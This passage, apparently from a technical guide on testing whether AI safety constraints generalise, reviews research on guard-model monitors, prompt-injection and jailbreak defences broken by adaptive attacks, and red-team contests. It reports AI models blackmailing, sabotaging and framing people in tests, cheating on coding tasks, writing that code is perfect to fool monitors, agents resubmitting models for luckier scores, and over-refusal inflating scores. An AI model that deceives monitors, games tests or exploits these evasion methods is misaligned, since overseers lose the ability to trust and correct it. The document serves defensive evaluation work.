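A new dataset may still contain a familiar kind of attack. Fomin therefore repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out every dataset in a category at once:

| Category | Accuracy with one dataset left out | Accuracy with the whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
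| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Injection through emails, files or tools | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The two collections of harmful requests resemble each other closely, so training on one helped the classifier recognise requests from the other. When trained on neither, it missed more than half of them. In the jailbreak and injection categories, removing the rest of the category from training made little difference, apparently because the datasets had so little in common. The classifier even scored 9.9 points higher on one injection dataset when the other two were missing from training.

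The bank should choose between these designs based on how it expects attacks to change. Leaving out one dataset simulates familiar attacks from a new source, such as another team's collection of role-play prompts, while leaving out the whole category simulates a kind of attack that nobody on the team has seen.

### Keeping known failures out of training

Showing that a test is new to a finished model is difficult because the developer has trained the model on very large safety datasets. When the model resists an attack, an outside tester can't tell whether it has generalised or was trained on that attack. Finding failures that are new to every model would be a research project in itself, and those failures would stop being new as soon as developers trained on them.

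Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, solve this problem by training their own models on deliberately limited data. Because they control the training set, they can leave well-known failures out of it and then use those failures to test generalisation.

The MOOD benchmark tests guard models, which are separate classifiers that flag or block unsafe inputs or outputs. Each guard model was trained on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, then tested on seven types of failure that this set left out. Four of these are jailbreaks, insecure code, extreme flattery, and false claims that a tool worked. In a fifth, the assistant secretly uses a tool, for example to email a user's data to somebody else. In the "scheming" conversations, the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful aim and a plan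 to avoid detection. In the "controlling" conversations, the assistant subtly steers users into harming themselves.

Feng and colleagues audited the data for leakage by giving a language model a description of each failure type and asking whether sampled conversations matched it. Between 92.8% and 100% of the test conversations matched, compared with at most 4% of the training conversations for every type except controlling behaviour, where 7.8% matched. They attributed most of these training matches to mistakes by the language model. But the guard model caught controlling behaviour more often than any other failure, so it may have been less new than the others. The researchers also confirmed that the test conversations were similar to the training data in length and reading difficulty, since a monitor could otherwise have identified them by those features alone.

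With the threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe ones. It did much worse on most of the unseen types, as the second column below shows:

| Unseen failure | Guard model alone | With two novelty detectors | Guard model also trained on the other six types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% | 61.2% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.7% | 30.7% |
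| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 2.2% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% | 58.2% |
| Controlling behaviour | 82.7% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| **Mean of the seven** | **31.3%** | **39.2%** | **51.8%** |

The monitor in the third column includes two detectors that measure how far a conversation differs from the training data, whether or not it looks unsafe. One uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model trained on safe conversations. The other uses the Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how far the guard model's internal activity is from its usual range on safe conversations. The monitor adds a multiple of the detectors' score to the guard model's score. Feng and colleagues chose that multiple using only familiar conversations, so the unseen failures remained a fair test.

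The reported average recall, the share of unsafe conversations caught, rose from 38.8% to 45.7%. Both averages include the familiar unsafe conversations as an eighth test set, so they are higher than the means in the table. On the seven unseen types alone, the gain is about eight points, and nearly all of it comes from failures that the guard model already caught some of the time. Still, adding the detectors to a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters gave slightly better average recall than a guard model with 32 billion parameters and no detectors.

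The disadvantage is that the monitor can also flag harmless conversations that are unlike the training data. When the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, but the monitor with both detectors flagged 97.8%. The false alarms came mainly from the Mahalanobis detector. Adding only that detector to the guard model produced a false alarm rate of 98.4%, which fell to 7.6% after the researchers gave the detector 20 safe Swahili examples. This remedy takes little data, but somebody first has to notice the false alarms and confirm that the conversations are harmless.

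The last column shows the usual leave-one-group-out test, in which the guard model was trained on the original data and six of the failure types, then tested on the seventh. Training on more failure types helped considerably on average but barely helped on insecure code. Some of the gain came from similarity between failure types. Training on hidden tool use alone raised recall on false claims about tools from 0.6% to 28.4%, almost as much as training on all six other types did.

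The researchers could not control what the underlying Gemma model had read in pretraining, which surely included discussions of jailbreaks and insecure code. They argue that a guard model learns what counts as unsafe mostly from later training. The very low recall on several types supports this, since anything the model had read about them did not help it much. The results show how guard models trained on narrow data generalise, but their practical relevance is limited because a commercial guard model trained on many more kinds of failure would probably catch more.

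### When the groups are too alike

AdvGuard, described in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, October 2026), had far better results. It detects users who try to extract an application's system prompt through a series of queries. Nayan, Ji and colleagues held out each of four attack families in turn. On average, AdvGuard caught 99.98% of attacks from the held-out family, and it raised no false alarms.

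The four families generate their queries differently, using paraphrasing, automated optimisation, random mutation, and an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning. But AdvGuard links each query to the most similar earlier one, and its main classifier receives only the strength and pattern of these links, not the wording of the queries. All four attacks send many variations on the same request, so they may give this classifier almost identical inputs. Nayan and colleagues found that attack sequences formed tight clusters, well apart from ordinary conversations.

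The result is therefore good evidence that AdvGuard can recognise another attack that keeps rephrasing its queries. It is much weaker evidence about attackers who need only two or three queries or make each one look unrelated to the last. The researchers acknowledge that very short sessions and varied wording could evade detection. They also split the harmless prompts at random, so the absence of false alarms was shown only for familiar kinds of harmless use. In separate tests on longer conversations, the whole system wrongly flagged 1.3% to 3.4% of harmless queries.

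A tester can check for this problem by training a classifier to identify an input's group from the same information that the detector receives, much as Fomin did with datasets. If the classifier can't tell the attack families apart, they are effectively one group for that detector. Even if it can, the families may differ only in ways that don't matter.

Groups can also share a feature that never varies between tests. King and colleagues recorded all their main sessions with the same agent software, which always wrote files to a temporary folder. One detector had an AUC of 0.874 on unseen attack families, but only 0.662 on sessions recorded with different software. The researchers found that the score dropped because the detector relied on the number of temporary files, which was zero in 57% of the new sessions. Leaving out attack families could not have exposed this, because every family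 was recorded with the same software. In the bank example, if all five attack families mention the other customer by name, an assistant that has learned to react to names could do well in all five tests.

### From classifiers to the model's own behaviour

All four of these studies, and the work on jailbreak detectors by Tehabsim and colleagues, tested classifiers rather than whether a language model keeps its own rules. Fomin points out that the experiments show what a classifier detects but cannot show whether the underlying model would refuse. A model may recognise a forbidden request and still comply when its trained aims conflict. The gaps in these studies therefore poorly predict how much a model's own violation rate would rise.

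The direction of the effect probably carries over. Wang and colleagues tested their fine-tuned Llama model on unseen jailbreaks, which was in effect one round of the same procedure applied to a model's own refusals, and that model also did worse on the new kinds of input. The practical advice about groups, near-copies and worst cases applies equally to both, because it concerns only the data.

The main obstacle is the amount of training required. Each of Fomin's classifiers took minutes to train, so 17 rounds were easy, whereas the bank would have to repeat its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for every group. This may be practical for a small assistant and five attack families, but the developer of a very large model needs a design that works with a single training run.

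If the bank starts from a vendor's finished chat model, the vendor may already have trained that model to resist role play. Role play would then be familiar to the assistant even if the bank left it out of its own examples, and the violation rate for that family would be lower than the bank's training alone would produce. The bank could measure the effect of its own training more accurately by starting from a version that has had pretraining but no safety training, if the vendor will supply one.

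## Reserving tests for a model that is trained only once

Leave-one-group-out testing requires repeating the training for every group, which is too expensive for the developer of a frontier model. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI prepared its GPT-5.6 model to resist prompt injection. Training GPT-Red, the model that generated the attacks, took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. Cross-validating GPT-5.6 with ten groups would require ten more runs of roughly that size.

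Developers train the large model once, leaving out test material at increasing distances from the training data, such as stronger attacks of a familiar kind, a new dataset, and an entire kind of task. They can also vary what they leave out by repeating the experiment on smaller models or with short additional training runs, which take less compute.

A reserved test measures the model that customers will use, whereas each model in cross-validation is trained without some of the finished model's training data. But the finished model never trains on the reserved material, so if the bank reserves every attack that arrives through an uploaded file, its customers get an assistant with no training against such attacks.

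One run also gives only one result for each reserved group, so the findings depend heavily on which groups the developer reserves. In the bank's illustrative cross-validation, the violation rate was 1% when role play was left out and 30% when uploaded files were left out. If the bank had reserved only role play, it would have missed the problem with uploaded files.

### The reserved tests for GPT-5.6

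GPT-Red attacked models in simulated tasks by changing text that an outsider could plausibly control, such as an email or a search result. Wallace and colleagues ran the attacks several times against a model to measure their strength, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. In each area of use, such as web search or calls to a developer's tools, they kept one whole dataset for testing. None of the training against attacks covered agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs to complete a software task.

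A fresh red-team exercise used scenarios from a public 2025 prompt-injection competition. GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in these scenarios and could revise each attack after seeing how the model responded. The exercise also included replays of attacks that human competitors had written.

| Reserved material | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger half of the generated attacks | Strength of the attacks | Resisted over 50% |
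| One dataset in each area of use | Tasks and scenarios | Resisted over 50% |
| All agentic coding | The whole area of use | Resisted over 50% |
| Fresh red-team exercise | Scenarios, and attacks revised against this model | Under 4% of attacks succeeded |
| Human-written attacks | Scenarios and authors | Resisted 100% |

The highest figure in the first three rows was 89%. In the last row, the automatic grader recorded one successful attack, but a person checked it and found the grader was wrong.

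Both the distance and the difficulty of the attacks vary across the table, so it can't show how distance alone affects resistance. The generated attacks in the first three rows included many that had worked before, while the human competitors wrote theirs in 2025, before GPT-5.6 existed. To measure the effect of distance, a tester would need attacks at each level that succeed about equally often against the same reference model.

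The result of the fresh exercise is encouraging, but although the scenarios were new, the attacker was GPT-Red, which had also produced the training attacks. The human attacks came from other people, but nobody adapted them to GPT-5.6. Neither test therefore shows how well the model resists a person who studies it and adjusts their attacks. However, the exercise left out the additional safeguards in OpenAI's products, so an equally skilled attacker should succeed less often against those products.

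Models can score much higher on tests that are closer to their training data. Wallace and colleagues also tested attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, a method that GPT-Red had learned to use. GPT-5.1, which was not trained against GPT-Red, resisted 5.2% of these attacks, while GPT-5.6, which was, resisted 95.9%. This is good evidence that the training worked, but it is only weak evidence of how well GPT-5.6 would resist methods GPT-Red has not found.

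### Training on the test and training on something unlike it

Tests kept out of training also help a developer choose between training methods. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas resembling their blackmail test, its behaviour improved on that test but not on the held-out audits. Training on chats in which the model advised users on their own dilemmas generalised better.

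The chats involved no tools and no threat to the model, whereas the original test gave it the opportunity to blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Training on about 3 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) of advice brought the average misbehaviour rate on that test to about 1%. Reaching that rate with test-like dilemmas had taken 85 million tokens.

The advice worked well because it was high in quality as well as different from the test. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than the 22% with no extra training. Leaving out a similar step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%.

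Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas resembling the test and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test itself. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

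In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. When they trained a smaller model on similar documents, the improvement lasted through subsequent reinforcement learning. Developers need to check whether such improvements last, because later training can erase the effects of earlier training.

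### How far the benefits of training reach

OpenAI published two studies in 2026 that measured the effects of training far from the training data, and they had very different results.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution. They compared this model with one that had the same amount of training on the standard data alone. The new model did better on 44 of 53 independently constructed evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model did significantly worse on three evaluations.

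The researchers then repeated the experiment with different subjects left out. When the added conversations were all about health, the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations about other subjects. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. When health and science were left out, the model still improved on tests of medical and mental-health advice. When the researchers used the original conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly. The gains therefore came from what the training rewarded, not from exposure to the conversations alone.

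The average gain was smaller on the 16 of the 53 evaluations based on data from real use, at 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. The model also refused more often than the baseline, in 23.9% of responses to the alignment evaluations compared with 13.2%, and in 2.7% of everyday chats compared with 1.5%. Refusals don't explain all of the improvement, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only prompts that neither model had refused.

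Jagadeesh and colleagues also question how far outside the training distribution these evaluations are. A conversation about honest medical advice and a test of deception in programming share little text, but both may depend on a general tendency to be honest. Training on one would then improve the other, which would help a developer, but it also means a tester can't assume that a new subject or format tests anything new.

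OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effect of this training faded as the tests became less like the training documents. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and the later training that makes a model useful as an assistant. The researchers took a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that make good choices, and a second on the same number about systems that make bad choices. A third copy received no such documents. All three then received the same training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

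On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected, with the one trained on good choices first and the one trained on bad choices last. The gap was smaller on textbook-based questions, which were slightly further from the documents. In chat tests, the two copies with extra documents behaved about equally well overall, and both did at least as well as the third copy. On agentic tests, the three copies' averages did not differ significantly.

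Without the control copy trained on bad choices, the chat results would have looked like evidence that documents about good choices improve behaviour. Documents about bad choices had much the same effect, so OpenAI suggests that simply making AI alignment more prominent may have caused the improvement. The bank could use a similar control in a small experiment, training one assistant on examples of good privacy decisions and another on banking examples unrelated to privacy.

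In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had much more success training models on documents that explained a developer's rules and the reasons for them. After this midtraining, they fine-tuned the models on short conversations that followed the rules, then tested them as email agents that discovered they might be replaced and had a chance to prevent it by causing harm. Harmful behaviour fell from 68% to 5% with Qwen2.5 32B and from 54% to 7% with Qwen3 32B. When the models were fine-tuned on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, the rates were 48% and 14%.

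A simpler experiment by Li and colleagues suggests how the documents might help. They first trained two copies of a Llama model on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. Both copies were then fine-tuned on identical conversations expressing those preferences. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second favoured pro-American positions on political questions. The conversations were consistent with either rule, and the documents influenced which one the model learned.

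The two midtraining results don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI's documents mostly described fictional choices, and no later safety training built on them. Li and colleagues' documents, by contrast, explained the behaviour that the fine-tuning then demonstrated. The advantage of such documents may also shrink with more training. Qwen3 32B eventually did about as well without the documents when it was fine-tuned on up to 80,000 examples that included written reasoning. A developer can use small experiments like these to choose a training method, but needs to confirm the result on the large model.

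### Training on the test

A calculation shows what a developer loses by training on a reserved test. Suppose the bank has 100 candidate assistants, ten of them sound, meaning that they keep the constraint even in unfamiliar situations. All ten sound candidates pass a reserved test, but so do ten of the 90 unsound ones. If the bank picks at random from the 20 that passed, it has a 50% chance of getting a sound assistant, compared with 10% if it picks from all 100.

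Now suppose the bank trains every candidate until it passes, and this teaches the unsound ones to pass without making any of them sound. All 100 candidates pass, but only ten are sound, so the bank's chance is back to 10%. The same calculation in odds is:

odds of soundness after a pass = odds before the test × (share of sound candidates that pass / share of unsound candidates that pass)

Before the test, the odds that a candidate is sound are 1 to 9. If all sound candidates and 11.1% of unsound ones pass, the ratio in brackets is 9 and the odds for a candidate that passes become 1 to 1. If every candidate passes, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 9.

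In the worst case, test-like training teaches a model only how to pass one particular test. Kutasov and colleagues' training improved behaviour in similar dilemmas but not in the audits, so it taught the model more than that.

### Choosing between many versions

A developer can also make a test's results misleading without training on it, by using them to choose between versions of a model. Suppose the bank produces 20 versions of its assistant, each of which leaks data in 5% of attacks, and tests each version on its own random sample of 200 attacks. By chance, the lowest of the 20 measured rates will be about 2.4% on average, less than half the true rate, although no version is better than any other.

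The damage is greater if the engineers use each score to decide what to try next. Picking at random from finished candidates that pass gives the 50% chance in the example above. If the engineers instead adjust the training data after every failure and test again, they are closer to training on the test, because they are using the scores to search for whatever passes. This search is usually much less efficient than training on the test directly, so the test loses its value more slowly.

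### Publishing the test

Once a test is published, the pretraining data of later models may include it, along with discussions of how a model ought to respond. Kutasov and colleagues could rule this out because their two main models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. Anyone testing a newer model would need a new scenario or evidence that the old one was not in the training data.

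The bank can keep its test conversations private, but it also has to keep them out of its own later training data. They could easily end up there if the engineers collect training examples from the assistant's logs, because the logs will contain the tests too. Labelling each test conversation when it is created would let the engineers filter it out.

### Training on a related signal

A test can become less reliable even if nobody trains on it, publishes it or uses it to choose a model. Researchers demonstrated this in 2026 with Qwen3 8B and programming tasks that the model could pass by cheating, for example by writing the expected answer directly into its code. The model lost reward whenever a monitor judged its work suspicious. Some monitors were language models that read the code and sometimes the written reasoning. Others were probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity.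 The researchers trained against one monitor at a time and measured the effect on the others.

Training against a probe made all the language-model monitors worse at distinguishing cheating from honest work, and training against a weak language-model monitor made the probes worse at this. But training against a strong language-model monitor made most of the other monitors better, so the effect is hard to predict.

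The researchers measured a monitor's ability to tell cheating from honest work with *d′*, the difference between its average suspicion scores for the two, in standard deviations. In one run against a weak monitor, the model began to write hundreds of times that its code was perfect, even when the code was honest. A strong monitor not used in the training then gave honest work higher suspicion scores, and its *d′* fell from 3.75 to 1.25, which corresponds to a fall in AUC from 0.996 to 0.810.

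A monitor can also miss more cheating without getting worse at distinguishing it from honest work. If everything the model writes starts to look less suspicious, cheating may score below the old alarm threshold but still above honest work. The developer can then fix the problem by lowering the threshold, but that doesn't help when the scores for cheating and honest work overlap more than before.

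The evidence is preliminary because it comes from one small model on one kind of task, with wide margins of error. Most monitors also got slightly worse when the training used no monitor. Still, a developer who plans to train with one monitor and test with another has good reason to measure the effect in a small experiment first. For example, if the bank penalises its assistant whenever a guard model detects a leak, the assistant may learn to disclose data in wording that the final test's judge also fails to detect.

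### Separate tests for improvement, selection and the final check

A long search for better training methods puts tests under particular strain. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to run such a search. The agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception, jailbreaks and privacy violations. They proposed 1,601 methods in all, and the researchers gave the tests three separate roles:

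- **Improvement.** The agents tried to raise the scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure. They knew which benchmarks these were but never saw the test examples.
- **Selection.** The researchers took the leading methods and chose the one that did best on another benchmark, which the agents could not see.
- **Final check.** An auditing model invented new scenarios and held conversations with the trained model. The researchers did not use the results to choose anything.

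The held-out benchmark was in files that the agents' user account had no permission to read. For each improvement benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method got an overall score of zero if it failed to improve just one benchmark. An ordinary average of 80%, 80% and 0% would be 53%, which would hide the failure.

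For all ten failures, the method with the best improvement score also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. This was a fair test because the benchmark had not been used to pick those methods. The researchers then used the benchmark to select methods for the audits, so it became a validation set for that choice and the audits became the independent test. The selected methods did better than the untrained models in almost all audits.

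Using several benchmarks for improvement, rather than one, made an important difference. When one team of agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. Three more teams each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark, and on average their best methods made almost no difference on the benchmarks they had not used. Some methods also raised their scores just by making the model refuse more, so the researchers needed a separate check for over-refusal.

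Very high improvement scores did not always mean better behaviour in the audits, which gave marks from 1 (safest) to 10. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these failures, so they can't say whether progress had really stopped. But the bank could use the same comparison to decide when to stop working on a benchmark.

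A monitor found 39 attempts by the agents to cheat, and in 26 of these an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Human engineers can do the same without meaning to cheat if they rerun a disappointing test and keep the better result. The bank should therefore decide in advance how many runs to do and report all of them.

Some of the held-out benchmarks also differed more than others from the ones the agents worked on. For prompt injection, the agents worked on text tasks and the held-out benchmark tested an agent with tools. For privacy, the held-out benchmark was another part of a benchmark that the agents were already trying to improve scores on. Readers therefore learn little from the label "held out" unless the developer also describes what was new about the test.

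The methods kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had used. This supports using small experiments to choose training methods, but the original models had about 2 to 7 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has.

### Whether to train on a good measure

The calculation with 100 candidates strongly supports keeping a good test in reserve, but it assumes that the developer can train several models and discard those that fail. Only one in five candidates passes, so the bank would have to train five on average to get one that does. If a developer can afford only one large training run, the resulting model has an 80% chance of failing the test, and if it fails, the developer must find a way to fix it.

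The calculation also assumes that training on the test doesn't make any unsound candidate sound. If 60 of the 100 were sound after training, the bank would have a 60% chance of getting a sound assistant, better than the 50% from selection, even though the test could no longer distinguish the candidates because they all passed. Training on a measure is the better choice when it increases the number of sound models by enough to make up for the lost information, but the developer can't use the same test to find out whether it has.

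Selection also achieves little when sound candidates are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of candidates are sound and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, about 2% of those that pass will be sound. Candidates from one team tend to share data and ideas, so several failures in a row suggest that the team's approach is worse than it had assumed. The team would then do better to change its approach than to keep training similar candidates until one passes.

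Kutasov and colleagues think it sensible to train directly against a narrow problem, such as susceptibility to one specific jailbreak. They advise against it when the test represents a much broader failure, as the blackmail scenario did, because the training may fix only the symptom. Wallace and colleagues' split of the generated attacks is a compromise, since GPT-5.6 could learn from one half while the other remained available as a test. The split works less well for detecting new kinds of failure, because both halves came from the same source.

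After seeing a 30% violation rate on uploaded files, the bank should train its assistant against those attacks and keep some of the files out of training to check that the fix worked. To learn how the assistant handles unfamiliar attacks, the bank would need to reserve a different kind of attack, such as instructions hidden in the reference line of a payment, and test the assistant on it only after choosing the final version.

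## Planning a red-team campaign against one constraint

A held-out test covers only the kinds of input that somebody thought to hold out, so the bank also needs people to try to make its assistant leak. In open-ended red teaming, testers look for any bad behaviour. In a targeted campaign, they look for violations of one rule, starting from a hypothesis about which inputs the training covered poorly. The bank might suspect, for example, that its assistant leaks when a request contains no name, because every forbidden example in the training data had one. Open-ended testing can find failures that nobody anticipated, but it leaves unplanned gaps in coverage. In a targeted campaign, testers choose a few kinds of input to test thoroughly and ignore the rest.

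### Two early campaigns

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic asked 324 American crowdworkers to make an AI assistant behave badly on any topic they liked, and collected 38,961 attacks. About 50 people wrote roughly 80% of these. Anthropic paid most of the workers per batch of conversations, and some reused a template with a word or two changed. When reviewers reread 1,000 of the attacks, they often disagreed about which had succeeded.

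The attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected also had uneven coverage. The models had learned some Python, but the researchers saw no requests for malicious code. Anthropic staff had found that role play worked against one type of model, but the dataset contained no role-play attacks. It did include 916 attacks that sought personal information, and the assistant had apparently made up some of the addresses it gave in reply. The researchers suggest combining free exploration with a list of attack types for testers to work through.

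Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a campaign against a single rule, that a system continuing stories must never add an injury (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). The team trained a classifier on 166,210 labelled extracts, mostly from fan fiction, to block any continuation in which somebody got hurt. They then attacked the classifier in three rounds and added the successful attacks to its training data. In the first round, contractors wrote the attacks by hand (1,492 training examples). In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased them (12,514 examples). In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its score (4,904 examples).

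Contractors needed an average of 20 minutes to get an injury past the original classifier by hand, and 13 minutes with the tool. Against the final classifier, they needed 44 minutes by hand and 26 with the tool. But on ordinary stories, each classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, so few that the test could hardly have detected an improvement. The time needed to find a failure is therefore a useful measure when random sampling finds almost none.

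That measure depends on what the testers accept as a failure. The contractors tended to submit borderline cases, such as an injury that the text only implied. The researchers used the same tool and found failures that were more blatant. The doubled times therefore show that borderline failures became harder to find, but they give less evidence about serious ones.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

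In a static attack, the tester fixes the inputs in advance and does not adjust them to the model being tested. An adaptive attack changes in response to the model or its defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks against 12 published defences. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero, but the original tests had mostly used static attacks or automated ones that took no account of the defence.

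All the new attacks followed the same four-step loop. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores the results, selects the most promising, and updates its approach before the next round. Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker:

- A gradient-based attacker uses the model's parameters to calculate which changes of wording should bring it closer to a violation.
- A reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model that trains on the scores of its own attempts. It also received the part of each paper that explained how the defence worked.
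- A search attacker keeps a varied pool of earlier attempts and has a language model rewrite them, with up to 800 queries to the target.
- Human attackers took part in an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers chose the attacks that they expected to work best against each defence:

| How the defence works | Defences | Success rate of automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
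| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% to 99% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filters text with a separate model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 90% to 94%, except PIGuard at 71% |
| Relies on a secret the attacker does not know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

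The rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The figure for MELON is for an attacker who knows how the defence works. Without that knowledge, the attack succeeded 76% of the time. PIGuard had a better result, but it also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

The underlying model also mattered. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, depending on the defence. A standard static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence added, so a tester who used only that attack would have thought the model immune. The search succeeded 75% of the time against the same undefended model.

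### Defences trained on known attacks

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign are the defences most relevant to whether a learned constraint generalises, because their developers trained models on example attacks in the hope that the models would resist others. Circuit Breakers defends against jailbreaks, and the other two defend against prompt injection. The reinforcement-learning attacker defeated Circuit Breakers on every request in a public set of harmful requests, and StruQ in every case tried. Most of its attacks imitated instructions from the system's operator.

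MetaSecAlign is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B, so the original model can serve as a baseline. Nasr and colleagues tested both on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent reads material containing hidden instructions:

| | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the static attack | 35% | 5% |
| Success of the adaptive search | 100% | 96% |
| Median queries before the first success | 14 | 37 |

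MetaSecAlign's training involved no tool calls, but AgentDojo requires them. The fall from 35% to 5% therefore suggests that resistance to the familiar attack carried over to a new setting. That resistance hardly carried over to new attacks, but a tester who changed only the setting would have concluded that the constraint generalised well. The training slowed the attacker down, though a median of 37 queries is still very few.

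Nasr and colleagues compare these results with earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed to protect against adaptive ones. Generating new attacks against the current model throughout training did protect it, but only against the kinds of attack used. Training language models on attacks has also sometimes worked better, as with GPT-5.6, but Wallace and colleagues tested that model with new attacks from GPT-Red, which had also supplied the training attacks.

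### Whether the attacker is unrealistically strong

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power. Many real attackers have less, but Nasr and colleagues want to know whether a defence works, not how much computation it takes to break. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the system's design and has ample computing power, so that the result reflects the strength of the defence and not the attacker's limits. Nasr and colleagues accept that some defences, such as encryption, can legitimately rely on an attack requiring more computation than anybody has. They do not accept this justification for a defence that a cluster of graphics processors could defeat in 24 hours.

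When the search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. One of the bank's customers could send that many messages in an afternoon. However, the search used a strong language model to write its attacks and, against the filters, had access to the filter's confidence score, and few customers would have both.

The number of messages an attack takes still matters to the bank, which could lock an account after 20 suspicious ones. The lock would reduce the danger to customers but would not make the model follow the constraint more reliably. To test whether the constraint generalises, the bank should therefore switch the lock off and use the strongest attacker available to it. To estimate the danger to customers, it should switch the lock on and limit the attacker to what a customer could really do.

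### What human contests add

People found attacks that the automated search missed when Nasr and colleagues compared the two on 29 combinations of model, defence and task. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each combination and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

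*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger, three-week contest run by the AI security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants attacked AI agents by placing instructions in emails, files and web pages that the agents would read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. Participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

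Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, at 0.5% of attempts, but still succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%, and succeeded in all 37. These figures do not estimate how often attacks succeed in real use. Participants could read the conversation before writing an attack and knew which action they had to cause, whereas a real attacker would have to find this out. Participants also had only one turn, so the contest did not measure what an attacker might achieve over a longer conversation.

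The contest shows how much a result can depend on who takes part. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the task as a simulation, and these worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Without that person, the organisers might have missed the most widely effective attack in the contest.

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker target, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Resistance to attacks developed on a weak model is therefore poor evidence of robustness, and if the bank borrows attacks from elsewhere, it should start with ones that have beaten well-defended models.

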